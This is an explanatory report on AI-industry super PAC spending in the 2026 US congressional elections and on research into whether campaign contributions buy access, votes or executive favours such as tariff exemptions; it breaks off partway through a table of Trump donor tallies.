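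The networks have an obvious reason to avoid mentioning AI, since polls show that most voters are sceptical of it and do not want data centres nearby. But if an advertisement leaves out AI and the candidate wins, the result shows at most that the advertising worked, not that voters wanted the lighter or stricter regulation the donor favours. Some advertisements have addressed AI, including an early one by Leading the Future against Bores, which argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules.

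Supporting both parties makes sense because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and neither party usually has that many seats. The tracking site run by Citation Needed shows how Leading the Future's super PACs had divided their spending by July 2026:

- $9.3 million to support Republicans
- $7.2 million to support Democrats
- $8 million to oppose Democrats
- nothing to oppose Republicans

Almost all of the $8 million went to opposing Bores. Molly White, the researcher who runs the site, told NPR that one junior member of Congress would probably have little effect on AI law. She thinks the networks mainly want to send a message to other candidates. If the message works, a network can influence many candidates by punishing only a few. Public First tried to prevent this by spending about $15 million in support of Bores, who lost.

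Most of the candidates the networks supported have won. By early July, Leading the Future had supported 28 candidates, of whom 25 had won their primaries, one had lost and two had not yet had theirs, according to CNBC. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races, and all except Bores had won.

These rates are weak evidence of what the money achieved, because a network can raise its rate by supporting candidates who are going to win anyway. Suppose it backs 70 near-certain winners and 20 candidates in close races, half of whom win. It can report 80 wins out of 90, or 89%, although it did no better than chance in the close races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, describes cryptocurrency PACs doing this by spreading fairly small sums across safe races. The money may still buy goodwill from the winners.

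### A Republican primary in Texas

Gober's primary, for the seat of retiring Republican congressman Michael McCaul, shows how these methods work together. By late February 2026, American Mission had spent about $747,000 to support Gober, including about $372,000 to broadcast one advertisement. The advertisement called him a "Trump conservative" who "knows how to win a fight". It did not mention AI explicitly, but it referred to his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China".

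American Mission spent $747,000 on advertising for Gober, who won the nomination in March. That was nearly half of all the advertising on his behalf, according to figures from the tracking firm AdImpact quoted in the Tribune. The same amount would have been a small part of the advertising in a contested Senate race.

The Tribune writes that the advertisement helped Gober win, which is plausible. But American Mission chose a candidate who already had useful connections from serving as the chief lawyer for Musk's super PAC, so nobody can tell from this one race whether he would have won without the money.

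American Mission's support for another Texas Republican, Tom Sell, is a clearer case of the selection problem. The group stayed out of the first round, in which Sell won 40% of the vote, more than double the share of any rival. It then spent about $579,000 supporting him in the opening weeks of the runoff, so this spending cannot have caused his first-round lead.

Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Tribune that the networks try to "elect kindred spirits" rather than change the minds of less sympathetic candidates.

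By mid-March, Public First had also spent money in Texas, though less than a third as much as American Mission. Its Republican arm spent almost $480,000 on Carlos De La Cruz and about $234,000 on Alex Mealer. Its Democratic arm spent close to $150,000 on Colin Allred, a former congressman. Mealer told the Tribune that she wanted clear, uniform rules across the country and supported Trump's legislative framework for AI, under which Congress would override many state laws. That sounds closer to Leading the Future's view, so voters could not have relied on a backer's name to work out a candidate's position.

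### The Delaware companies

Super PACs must disclose their donors. They must also report the name and address of anyone they pay more than $200 in a year, with the date, amount and purpose of each payment. In a May 2026 complaint, the Campaign Legal Center accused American Mission and Think Big of breaking this rule.

More than 94% of American Mission's spending had gone to Summit Ridge Media Group, and about 97% of Think Big's had gone to Lantern Production Consultants. Both companies registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and gave addresses at mail centres in Nevada. Neither had a website, and the center found no clients for either outside Leading the Future's network. Yet the super PACs reported paying them for a wide range of services, which in Lantern's case included polling, television advertising, direct mail and several kinds of consulting.

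The center argues that other firms must have done much of this work and that the super PACs should have named them. The names matter partly because super PACs are banned from coordinating with candidates. A consultant who works for both can pass plans between them, and outsiders can look for this only if they know whom the super PAC has hired.

A committee does not always have to name the firms that its suppliers hire. In 1983 the FEC allowed Walter Mondale's presidential campaign to report payments to its media company without listing that company's suppliers, because the company was separate from the campaign, had negotiated with it at arm's length and expected to have other clients. The center says that Summit Ridge and Lantern fail this test. It also cites Woody Jenkins, a 1996 Senate candidate who admitted routing payments through his campaign's media company so that his reports would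 not name a phone-bank firm with links to the white supremacist David Duke.

The center has strong evidence that the companies exist to serve the network, but it has not shown that they do no real work themselves, and that gap could decide the case. In 2022 three FEC commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint against MAGA PAC, partly because they thought a committee must report whom its supplier pays only when the supplier merely passes the money on. The center has challenged the dismissal in court.

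The payments have grown since the complaint, which covered about $10.5 million. By late October, American Mission had paid $17.4 million through Summit Ridge and Think Big had paid $21.3 million through Lantern, a total of $38.7 million. These figures come from The Intercept's analysis, which Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises. Leading the Future has defended its tactics as legal. The FEC could not act on the complaint during the campaign because it still lacked a quorum.

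### What the totals count

Published totals for AI political money differ by a factor of almost five. Some cover donations, while others cover what committees spent on elections. Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) and Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) give two of the larger fundraising totals. White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026) gives the largest spending total, which includes the cryptocurrency industry.

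| Total | Published | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $237 million raised | 12 June 2026 | 17 technology and AI political committees | Tech Oversight Project |
| More than $180 million given | 29 September 2026 | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to the industry's super PACs and nonprofits | Campaign Legal Center |
| $50.7 million spent | 29 October 2026 | The two main networks, in congressional primaries only | Sledge |
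| $250 million spent | 3 November 2026 | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs, in federal elections | White |
| $79 million spent | 5 November 2026 | AI super PACs, across 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |

The $180 million figure may be too high, because the Campaign Legal Center seems to have counted $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz's founders twice in its complaint. The $250 million figure is consistent with the $79 million figure, since White attributes $170.5 million of the $250 million to cryptocurrency groups.

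The $79 million is the best measure of what AI super PACs spent on the 2026 congressional elections. It includes smaller groups, such as one that the cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen set up, which spent $3.3 million supporting Bores. It excludes state races and the nonprofits' policy advertising. It must also exclude Musk's America PAC, which alone spent more than $79 million.

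## Do contributions buy access and decisions in Congress?

Donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them. To get around this selection problem, researchers have randomised whether donations were revealed, and have studied close elections and sudden changes in donation law. They have good evidence that donors get access. The evidence that donors get favourable decisions is much weaker, and most of it concerns small, capped gifts, whereas AI donors give to super PACs, which can accept unlimited sums.

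### Access: an experiment on 191 congressional offices

The best evidence on access comes from a randomised experiment that Kalla and Broockman (2016) describe in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. They built it into a campaign by CREDO Action, a liberal group with about 3.5 million members, for a bill to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group asked 191 members of the House of Representatives, all from the same party, to meet some of its supporters. None of the 191 had yet cosponsored the bill.

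In each district, the group found about a dozen supporters who had given money to political campaigns and were willing to attend a meeting. The researchers then sorted the offices into sets of three, matching them on features such as ideology, years in Congress and environmental voting record. They picked one office in each set at random. The email to that office described the visitors as local campaign donors, while the emails to the other two described them as local constituents. The visitors were donors in every case, so only the description varied. The emails did not include the visitors' names or the politicians they had supported.

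The table shows how often each group of offices offered a meeting. Each row includes the people in the rows above it.

| Who would attend | Offices told "constituents" (127) | Offices told "donors" (64) |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone from the office | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors were only slightly more likely to get a meeting, but they were more than three times as likely to meet somebody senior. If the word "donors" had made no difference, gaps as large as those in the second and third rows would have occurred by chance less than 1% of the time. The evidence on meetings with members themselves is weaker. Five of the 64 offices in the donor group offered a meeting with the member, compared with three of the other 127, and a gap that large would occur by chance about 7% of the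 time. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the numbers are so small.

The experiment does not show why the offices favoured donors. Staff may have hoped for money, or they may have assumed that donors knew more about policy or spoke for other party activists. It also does not show whether donations affect decisions. Only nine of the legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and Congress never voted on it.

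In a plain-language summary of the experiment, Kalla and Broockman argue that if ordinary donors get extra access so easily, big donors must get it even more easily. This is plausible, but the founder of a large AI company could probably meet a member of Congress without donating, so a donation may add less to a founder's access than to an ordinary constituent's.

Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez (2020) found no evidence that local officials treated political donors better than other engaged citizens. *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?* tested how municipalities in California, Texas, Florida, New York and Pennsylvania responded to requests for public records. Making the request formally, under freedom of information law, did make municipalities more likely to comply and shortened the wait for a first reply.

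The two experiments are compatible. Answering a records request is a routine duty, and the staff who do it may not care who funds campaigns. A senior congressional official has little spare time and can choose who gets it.

### Measuring gains with close elections

Access is worth little to a company unless it leads to a favourable decision. Such decisions are hard to count, since a company might benefit from a contract, a tax clause or a decision not to investigate it, so economists often use share prices instead. If investors expect a politician to help a company, its shares should rise when that politician wins.

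Suppose two companies, A and B, are each worth $10 billion. A's PAC gives $5,000 to a candidate for Congress, and B's PAC gives $5,000 to her opponent. A's candidate wins by 200 votes out of 300,000. Over the next few days the stock market rises by 1%. Shares in both companies usually move in line with the market, but A's rise by 1.3% and B's by 0.9%. A has done 0.3 percentage points better than expected and B 0.1 points worse. The gap is 0.4 points, or $40 million for a company of this size.

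One pair of companies isn't enough evidence, because B might have lost a lawsuit that week. Over thousands of pairs, such unrelated events should cancel out, leaving the average value of having supported the winner. Statisticians call this method a regression discontinuity. It compares cases just above and just below a threshold, here the share of the vote needed to win.

The method deals with one form of the selection problem. Larger and more successful companies tend to support winners, so their shares might do better whatever the result. But no company can predict who will win a race decided by 200 votes, so companies that backed either side of a very close race should be alike on average.

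Even a large gap would not prove that the $5,000 bought anything. Lopez might help A because she shares its views or trusts its lobbyists. The comparison can also show no gap when A does benefit. If A and B are both AI companies and investors expect Lopez to vote for preemption, the shares of both may rise.

### Two close-election studies that disagree

Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch applied this method to nearly 3,000 companies. According to Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (2017), they collected data on nearly 150,000 corporate PAC contributions from 18,744 races for Congress, governorships and state legislatures between 1980 and 2010. They focused on races that ended within five percent of a tie. A company's share price rose by an average of only 0.05% when its candidate won, too little to distinguish from zero.

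The three researchers had expected to find substantial favours. In their brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they calculate that any benefit to a company from having one more candidate it supported in office is probably no more than 0.3% of the company's value. They also found no effect when they looked separately at Senate races, races for governor, larger or smaller companies, or elections after *Citizens United*.

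Close races leave out many of the most powerful politicians, such as committee chairs who are sure of re-election. The researchers therefore ran a second test on 119 Senate races from 2004 to 2010, using prices from the betting market Intrade. They checked whether a company's shares rose when its candidate's chances improved during the campaign, and again found no significant relationship. This test covers more kinds of race, but it still cannot measure the value of a politician whose seat is never in doubt.

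*Valuing Changes in Political Networks* (Akey, 2013) used the same basic method and found a large effect. It studied special elections, which fill seats in Congress that become vacant between general elections. In close ones, companies that had given to the winner outperformed companies that had given to the loser by 1.7% to 6.8% of their equity value within three to seven days. For a company worth $10 billion, that would be $170 million to $680 million. There was no such gap in special elections that were not close, which supports the finding, because investors would already have expected those results. The gap was about 3% in the version published in 2015, according to *The Political Power of Firms* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2025), a review of research on corporate influence.

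The type of election studied explains part of the disagreement. In a general election, voters fill every House seat and about a third of the Senate, and sometimes choose a president too. Share prices react to all of this, so the effect of any one race is hard to see. It is easier to see in the special elections Akey studied, because they usually happen on their own and seldom change which party controls Congress.

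Fowler and his co-authors have much more data, however. Special elections are rare, so a few companies with unusual news could change Akey's result, and the range from 1.7% to 6.8% is very wide. Small samples also tend to produce exaggerated estimates, because only a large estimate will stand out from the noise. General elections make each comparison in the larger study noisier, but the 0.3% limit already accounts for that. Akey's lowest estimate is more than five times this limit, so noise alone cannot explain the difference between the two studies.

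The studies also measure political connections differently. In general elections, Akey counted indirect connections, in which a company gives to a senior politician who passes money to a colleague in a close race. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference between companies) in indirect connections was associated with a 1.2% rise in share prices, compared with 0.5% for direct connections. These figures describe a company's whole set of connections, so they cannot be compared directly with an estimate for one extra politician.

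Akey does not believe that a few thousand dollars alone could produce the gains in special elections. Companies in the sample spent an average of $19 on lobbying for every dollar they gave to members of Congress, and about a third employed at least one former government employee. On this view, a contribution is a sign of a broader relationship, and investors are valuing that relationship.

The larger study is more convincing for the average corporate PAC gift. Akey's result may still hold for special elections, or for companies with unusually close ties to a candidate.

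### Why companies give so little

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock pointed out that if political donations bought valuable policies cheaply, companies ought to give far more. Any investment that reliably returned thousands of times its cost would attract more money until the return fell. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, showed that the puzzle had not gone away:

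- Defence contractors and people associated with them gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the government spent about $134 billion on defence procurement.
- Only 4% of PAC contributions to congressional candidates were at or near the legal limit of $10,000 over two years. The average was $1,700.
- Forty percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, did not have a PAC at all.

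In an earlier study of the sugar industry, Thomas Stratmann estimated that a $3,000 contribution made a vote for sugar subsidies almost certain. The House voted 267 to 146 to keep the subsidies in 1985, but Stratmann calculated that it would have rejected them by 210 to 203 without the industry's contributions. His estimates imply that $192,000 in contributions bought more than $5 billion in benefits over five years. Ansolabehere and colleagues doubted that contributions would stay so low if they were that profitable.

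Ansolabehere and colleagues also reviewed nearly 40 studies of votes in Congress. In about three out of four instances, contributions had no statistically significant effect, or larger contributions went with less support for the donor. One of these studies, by Bronars and Lott (1997), tested whether politicians vote differently when they are about to retire and no longer need donations. If their votes had depended on donations, they should change. Ansolabehere and colleagues counted only five of the study's 50 estimated effects of contributions as significant and in the expected direction.

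Ansolabehere and colleagues then did their own analysis of how often House members voted with the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, between 1978 and 1994. In the version most favourable to the idea that money matters, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs moved a member's score by at most two points out of 100. Replacing a Democrat with a Republican moved it by more than 30 points. When they followed the same members over time to control for each member's usual views, the effect of money disappeared.

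"Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" concludes that most political giving is a form of consumption, like giving to charity. People donate because they care about politics, enjoy taking part or are asked by a friend. This fits the average individual donor in 2000, who gave about $115. It also fits the 94 top corporate executives in the paper's sample, who gave about 0.05% of their annual pay to politics, close to the 0.04% of national income that went to campaigns.

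The largest gifts by AI executives fit this pattern less well. A person giving 0.05% of income would have to earn $50 billion a year to give $25 million, as Greg Brockman did to MAGA Inc., or $2 billion to give the $1 million that Dario Amodei gave to Public First's super PAC. Strong convictions about AI or an expectation of profit could explain such gifts. Their size shows that the donors think political money matters, but donors can be wrong about what it achieves.

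Bombardini and Trebbi respond to the puzzle by also counting lobbying, politically motivated charity, the value of political connections and the votes that a company can mobilise among its employees. In 2015–2016, the total for companies in the S&P 500 stock index averaged about $7 million, or 0.05% of revenue. The median was $2.6 million, while the median chief executive was paid $9.9 million. These sums are large enough to matter to a company but small compared with the value of many government decisions.

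Legal limits also push some money into political spending that PAC totals don't include. Fremeth, Richter and Schaufele (2018), in *Spillovers from Regulating Corporate Campaign Contributions*, found that limits on PAC gifts have large effects on companies' other political spending, such as lobbying. Small PAC gifts are therefore poor evidence that companies have no interest in buying influence.

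### When the rules on donations changed

If donations bring high returns, a company should lose value when the law stops it from giving. Ansolabehere, Snyder and Ueda (2004) tested this on about 450 Fortune 500 companies in *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Campaign Contributions*. They write that they began the study believing companies benefit substantially from donations.

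Their most relevant test concerns soft money, the unlimited sums that companies could once give from their treasuries to the political parties, officially for activities such as party building. Microsoft gave $4.2 million between 1999 and 2002, while IBM and Intel gave nothing. Congress banned these gifts in 2002, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban by five votes to four on 10 December 2003. Hardly anyone had been willing to predict the outcome, so the ruling gave investors new information.

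If soft money had been extremely profitable, the shares of large donors should have fallen by 1% to 5% relative to the market. Instead, they did better than the shares of companies that had given little or nothing.

| Soft money given, 1997–2000 | Change in share price on the day of the ruling |
|---|---|
| $1 million or more | –0.1% |
| $250,000 or more | –0.3% |
| $10,000 to $250,000 | –0.6% |
| $10,000 or less | –0.8% |

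After the researchers allowed for each company's usual movements, the differences between large donors, moderate donors and non-donors were not statistically significant. They concluded that the idea that political donations earn very high returns is "almost surely wrong".

Their figures do not fully support that conclusion. Given the margin of error, large donors could have lost about 0.3% of their value. For a company worth $50 billion, this would be $150 million, or about 150 times what the average large donor had given. The test is evidence against returns of a thousand times the gift, but it could easily miss returns of a hundred times. Investors may also have expected companies to find another way to give, though the researchers thought the ban would work.

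California provided four further tests. Its voters limited state campaign donations in 1988 and 1996, and federal judges struck down the limits in 1990 and 1998. If unlimited donations were valuable, the share prices of the state's politically active banks and utilities should have fallen, relative to those of similar companies elsewhere, when limits were imposed and risen when they were struck down. They moved in the expected direction in only one of the four cases.

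Share prices are an indirect measure, and comparing donors with other companies can miss policies that help both. Fouirnaies and Fowler (2021), in *Do campaign contributions buy favorable policies?*, avoided both problems by measuring how well a whole industry did. They studied insurers, which American states regulate and which are among the biggest donors in state politics. They compared the industry's results within each state before and after the rules on corporate donations changed. Across a range of outcomes, they found little evidence that insurers did better when they were free to give.

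There was a possible exception in states where voters elect the insurance commissioner, who regulates the industry. Some of the results suggest that contributions help insurers there. Wen's *Political Donations and Rent-Seeking* also found that influence depends on the setting. In states that already had more corruption, according to an index based on news coverage, health insurers that gave more to state officials received higher premiums from the public programmes Medicare and Medicaid. An average for all states could hide such an effect.

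### How influence could escape these tests

A donor may get results by threatening to help a politician's opponent. Chamon and Kaplan (2013), in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, set out a model in which candidate A defeats candidate B if:

b + ε + [W(τ_A) – W(τ_B)] + (m_A – m_B) > 0

Here b is the voters' average leaning towards A, and ε is a random change in opinion. Each candidate offers the interest group some amount, τ, of the policy it wants. Voters dislike this policy, so W(τ) falls as a candidate offers more of it. m_A – m_B is A's advantage in campaign spending.

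Only the difference between A's and B's spending matters, so keeping $10,000 away from B is as useful to A as receiving $10,000. Suppose the group offers A $2,000 for her support and threatens to give B $10,000 if she refuses. Refusing would leave her $12,000 worse off, so she will support the group as much as she would for a $12,000 gift, though campaign reports would show only the $2,000. B also has a reason to be friendly. If he supports the group, it gives A $2,000 instead of $10,000, which is worth $8,000 to him.

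This could solve Tullock's puzzle, since most of the influence would come from money that groups could spend but don't. It could also explain why studies of votes find so little influence. They often compare politicians who received a group's money with politicians who did not, but a threat can affect both. Kalla and Broockman compare this to judging the importance of guns in robberies by counting only the guns that robbers fire.

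Chamon and Kaplan checked their model against contributions to House candidates from 1984 to 1990. As the model predicts, groups without a strong party preference gave to both parties but very rarely to both candidates in the same race, and they gave mainly to candidates who won easily. This is only indirect evidence of threats, because a group that simply wanted access to future members of Congress would also choose likely winners.

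Donors may also get help with matters that never come to a separate vote. A member's party, voters and journalists watch how the member votes on a major bill, but few people notice a single clause within it. Akey gives the example of John Thune, who narrowly won a Senate seat in 2004. In his first year he inserted a provision into a transport bill that let a railway company apply for nearly $2.5 billion in federal funding. The company had contributed to his campaign, but it had also employed him as a lobbyist for two years, so the contribution may have added little. A government body later rejected the application as too risky for taxpayers.

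Committee chairs and party leaders have still more influence, because they can decide which bills get a hearing or a vote. Donors seem to know this, since Ansolabehere and colleagues report that these politicians raise substantially more than other members. *When Are Agenda Setters Valuable?* (Fouirnaies 2017) examines how donors target their counterparts in state legislatures. When a chair quietly drops a bill, researchers have no vote to study.

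Newer research has looked for this quieter influence. Bombardini and Trebbi describe several examples:

- Edoardo Teso (2025) found that corporate executives and directors give 11% more to members of Congress who join committees relevant to their company's business.
- Brogaard, Denes and Duchin (2021) found that companies got worse terms when they renegotiated government contracts after a politician they had supported unexpectedly left office.
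- Fan and Zhou (2023) found that companies lost market power, relative to others, when politicians they had supported lost committee seats.

Teso's result shows what executives hope to gain. The other two results are better evidence of favours, because the companies did not choose when their politicians would lose power. But both could still reflect the loss of a politician who had always agreed with the company, regardless of donations.

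The effects of donations are easier to find where officials can influence particular permits or contracts. Yu (2020), in a preliminary draft of *Returns to Political Contribution in Housing Markets*, reports that donors who gave about $1,000 to a mayor who narrowly won sold 12% more newly built housing as a result. *The Spoils of Victory* (2015), which also uses close elections, finds that public works companies in Brazil could expect extra contracts worth at least 14 times their contributions if they supported a winning candidate for the lower house from the ruling Workers' Party. A single member of the US Congress usually has less control over who benefits from a decision. US officials who rule on individual requests, such as applications for tariff exemptions, are more like mayors in this respect.

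Finally, a return can be large for a donor but too small for researchers to detect. The median company in the study by Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch was worth about $1 billion and gave $3,750 per election cycle, spread over several races. A gain of 0.3%, their upper limit, would be worth $3 million to this company, or 800 times its total contributions. Their best estimate, 0.05%, would be worth $500,000, although the true figure may be zero. The study is good evidence that PAC gifts do not greatly change corporate profits, but it does not show that the gifts are a waste of money.

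### Capped gifts and unlimited spending

Most of these studies concern gifts of a few thousand dollars, whereas the two AI networks spent millions for and against Alex Bores. Some of the studies are more informative than others about spending on that scale.

| Evidence | Money it concerns | Relevance to super PACs |
|---|---|---|
| Kalla and Broockman on access | Past donations of unstated size | High, since even unnamed donors got better access |
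| Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch on share prices | Capped PAC gifts | Low |
| Akey on special elections | Capped PAC gifts | Low |
| Ansolabehere and colleagues on votes | Capped PAC gifts | Low |
| Ansolabehere, Snyder and Ueda on soft money | Unlimited corporate gifts to parties | Moderate, but the test could detect only very high returns |
| Fouirnaies and Fowler on insurance | State donations under changing rules | Moderate |
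| Chamon and Kaplan on threats | A model with capped gifts | High in theory, with little direct evidence |

Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch checked elections after *Citizens United*, but the data described by Kellogg Insight end in 2010, the year of the ruling. The Public Affairs Council's *No PAC Money Quid Pro Quo*, which welcomes their findings, acknowledges that they had limited data from after the ruling. Their study also measured PAC contributions, which remained capped, so it could not test the effect of a company's super PAC donations.

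In Chamon and Kaplan's model, stricter limits on donations always weaken an interest group's influence, because they limit what it can threaten to spend. Super PACs have no such spending limit. A member of Congress who could once ignore a threat to spend $10,000 may take a threat to spend millions seriously. By the same reasoning, a rival network can reduce the threat by promising to spend on the other side, as Public First did for Bores.

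Rival spending may make politicians more dependent on their donors. Super PACs on the left and right partly cancel each other out in elections, according to research by Christian Cox (2023) that Bombardini and Trebbi discuss. But candidates then need more money to keep up. A candidate whom one AI network attacks may come to rely on its rival.

Share prices will be less useful for studying this money. Much of it comes from the personal wealth of founders and investors, and Andreessen Horowitz is a private firm with no publicly traded shares. The AI networks also want rules that would apply to the whole industry, which could help or hurt donors and non-donors alike. Fouirnaies and Fowler followed an entire industry through changes in the law, which fits this problem better, but their approach relied on differences between 50 states. Congress sets a single policy for the whole country, so researchers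 cannot observe what it would have decided about AI without the donations.

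## Does money given to the president's side bring favourable decisions?

A new law needs majorities in both chambers of Congress, but many executive branch decisions need only one official. The president can grant a pardon alone, and an agency can drop a lawsuit or exempt a single product from a tariff. Such decisions can help a donor without changing the rules for everyone else, and most voters never hear of them. Yu's study of mayors suggested that favours should be easiest to find in decisions like these.

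Trump also closely tracks which companies have donated and how much, according to four people familiar with the fundraising, cited in the New York Times article *Hundreds of Big Post-Election Donors Have Benefited From Trump’s Return to Office* (Yourish, Vogel and Smart, 2025). Lobbyists with connections to Trump advise clients to give to his favoured causes. One of them, the former White House official Harrison Fields, said donors were not being coerced and were "making business decisions".

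Trump has sometimes taken a personal interest in small decisions too. During his first term he tweeted about granting or withholding tariff exemptions himself, for example after dining with Apple's Tim Cook. The most detailed study of donors and presidential favour examines those exemptions.

### Exemptions from the tariffs on Chinese goods

Between July 2018 and September 2019, the Trump administration imposed tariffs averaging about 20% on almost all Chinese imports, worth about $550 billion a year. A company could ask the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) to exempt a product. The USTR said it was more likely to agree if the tariff would seriously harm American interests, if no substitute was available outside China, or if the product was not strategically important to China. Applicants could not appeal, and Congress did not oversee the process, according to Lehigh University's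 *Politically Connected Corporations Received More Exemptions from U.S. Tariffs on Chinese Imports*.

Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, collected 52,747 applications and analysed the 7,015 from publicly traded companies with complete data. The USTR had approved 14.6% of these. They looked up what each company's PAC had given to politicians in the 2016 election cycle. The tariffs did not yet exist, so companies could not have been giving to escape them.

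Companies whose applications were approved had given Republicans an average of $3.80 per $1 million of assets, compared with $1.70 for companies whose applications were rejected. The approved companies had given Democrats less than the rejected ones, an average of $0.31 compared with $0.57.

These companies might have differed in other ways, so the researchers estimated a model of this form:

Probability of approval = Φ(0.055R – 0.161D + 0.017L + other factors)

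R and D are a company's donations to Republicans and Democrats, and L is its spending on lobbying, all in dollars per $1 million of assets. The function Φ converts the total into a probability. A donation to Democrats therefore reduced a company's chances about three times as much as an equal donation to Republicans increased them.

The table shows what the model implies for an application that would otherwise have had an average chance of approval. Each change is for an increase of one standard deviation.

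| Company's political spending | Change in chance of approval | Resulting chance |
|---|---|---|
| Average | – | 14.6% |
| Substantially more to Republicans | +3.94 points | About 18.5% |
| Substantially more to Democrats | –3.40 points | About 11.2% |
| Substantially more on lobbying | +2.15 points | About 16.8% |

The donations were small. For a company with $7.3 billion in assets, which the researchers treat as typical, one standard deviation is about $44,000 in donations to Republicans or $13,000 to Democrats.

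The model accounts for each company's size, profitability, investment, research spending and industry, as well as the type of product and the USTR's own criteria. The researchers also tested other explanations. The USTR might have been protecting companies in Republican states from Chinese retaliation, favouring industries that usually support Republicans, or protecting large employers. Companies more exposed to political decisions might also have donated more. The results for donations held up in each test, but the result for lobbying lost statistical significance once the researchers allowed for differences between states.

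They estimate that political spending produced 94 extra approvals, about a tenth of the number expected without it. That is the net gain after subtracting applications that failed because the company had supported Democrats.

### Favour or better information

Political spending can help a company even if officials do it no favours. A company that often talks to officials may explain its case better, and officials may then make a better decision. Lobbying could work this way, and so could donations that bring access.

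Donations to Democrats help separate these explanations. Companies that gave to Democrats were less likely to have their applications approved, even when compared with companies that had given the same amount to Republicans. Giving to Democrats does not make an application less informative, but officials who rewarded supporters and punished opponents would produce this pattern.

A second test used the tariffs on steel and aluminium, which Trump also imposed in 2018. The Commerce Department decided which imports to exempt, supervised by an inspector general, and published the applications for comment. Among 14,671 requests from publicly traded companies, political spending was unrelated to approval. If donors simply wrote better applications, they should have done better here too. Fotak and colleagues think closer oversight prevented favouritism. But the department approved almost 89% of these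 requests, compared with 14.6% of requests for Chinese goods, so it had less reason to choose between companies.

Fotak and colleagues describe their findings as evidence of a quid pro quo. But nobody could have agreed in 2016 to trade a donation for relief from a tariff that did not yet exist. The findings fit better with officials treating past donations as a sign of loyalty. A company could then benefit without making a deal, and a company that had supported the other side could suffer.

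### How far to trust the tariff study

The study is observational, so companies that gave to Democrats may have differed in some way that the controls missed, such as criticising the tariffs more openly. The strongest safeguard against this is a test limited to cases in which several companies applied for the same product code and got different answers. The main results held in that test too.

One part of the data looks wrong. The paper states that the USTR almost never approved products on a list of industries that China considered strategic, but its summary table shows that such products made up 62% of approved applications and only 35% of rejected ones. The estimates for donations change little when the model leaves this factor out, so the main finding does not depend on it. The contradiction is still a reason for some caution about the data.

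The effects also seem very large for the sums involved. The average company filed about 19 applications, and the researchers value each approval at $51 million, based on how share prices reacted. They calculate that donating one standard deviation more to Republicans was worth $39 million to a company, about 900 times the extra amount donated. Ansolabehere, Snyder and Ueda had looked for returns of this size when the Supreme Court upheld the ban on soft money, and did not find them.

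The two results may be compatible. Companies could not have planned for a return from tariffs that nobody expected, and supporting the wrong party could have cost them money. Fotak and colleagues suggest that this risk helps to explain why companies give so little and often give to both parties. About three-quarters of the applications from donors came from companies that had given to both.

The study covers one programme under one president. The Biden administration left the process largely unchanged but did not accept new applications until October 2024, so Fotak and colleagues could not tell whether Democrats would use it the same way. They argue it is more important that nothing in the system prevented an administration from favouring its supporters.

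A more serious limitation for AI donors is that the study measures capped PAC donations to Republican politicians, most of them in federal races, and leaves out super PACs. Fotak and colleagues did check whether companies that had given to Trump's 2017 inauguration won more exemptions, and found no evidence that they did. They report this in one sentence, without the number of donors or a margin of error, so they could have missed a moderate advantage. It is still the most direct test of inaugural donations. Companies that hired lobbyists who had worked, or later worked, for the Trump administration did win more exemptions.

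### What investors expected

Share prices can also show whether investors expect a president to reward his supporters. Koch and Schiereck (2025), in *How CEO donations drive stock prices*, tested this after the 2024 election on the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 American companies. Five days after the vote, companies whose chief executives had favoured Republicans in their donations had outperformed those with Democratic-leaning chief executives by 3.5 percentage points, equivalent to $350 million for a company worth $10 billion.

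Investors may have expected favours for donors, or policies that would help the same companies anyway. An oil company is more likely than a solar company to have a Republican chief executive, and it could expect to gain from Trump's energy policy whether or not anyone there had donated. The study also covers donations made before the election, while most of the AI companies' gifts to Trump's causes came after it.

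Gaikwad used a different surprise to investors: US forces found Osama bin Laden on 1 May 2011, which suddenly improved President Obama's chances of re-election. Changes in companies' value over the following days were associated with which party they had supported, and the association was stronger for the presidency than for Congress. This fits the idea that a president can do more for a donor than a legislator can. But Obama's improved chances also made Democratic policies more likely to last, so the policy explanation remains possible here too.

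The tariff study offers more direct evidence on favours because it measures how investors reacted to decisions about individual companies. Share prices rose by about 0.5% in the five days around an approval. Among companies that had donated, those that leaned less towards Republicans gained 2.2%, while those that leaned more towards Republicans had no statistically significant gain. Investors seem to have bid up Republican donors' shares beforehand because they expected those companies to succeed. The comparison rests on only 254 approvals, and a similar test on rejected applications was inconclusive.

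### What the donor tallies count

Since 2025, journalists and watchdogs have compiled lists of Trump donors who later gained from his administration's decisions. Besides the New York Times investigation, the main lists are the Financial Times' *How dozens of Trump’s donors have benefited from his second term*, Sludge's *Trump's Corporate Favor Factory* (Moore, 2025) and Public Citizen's *Trump’s Inauguration Donor Pool Includes $50 Million in Contributions from Corporations*. The lists define a benefit in very different ways.

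| Tally | Donors covered | What counts as a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Yourish and colleagues | 346 who gave at least $250,000 after the 2024 election; 197 benefited | Pardons, jobs, new contracts, dropped cases, favourable rules or access to the president, including benefits to the donor's whole industry |
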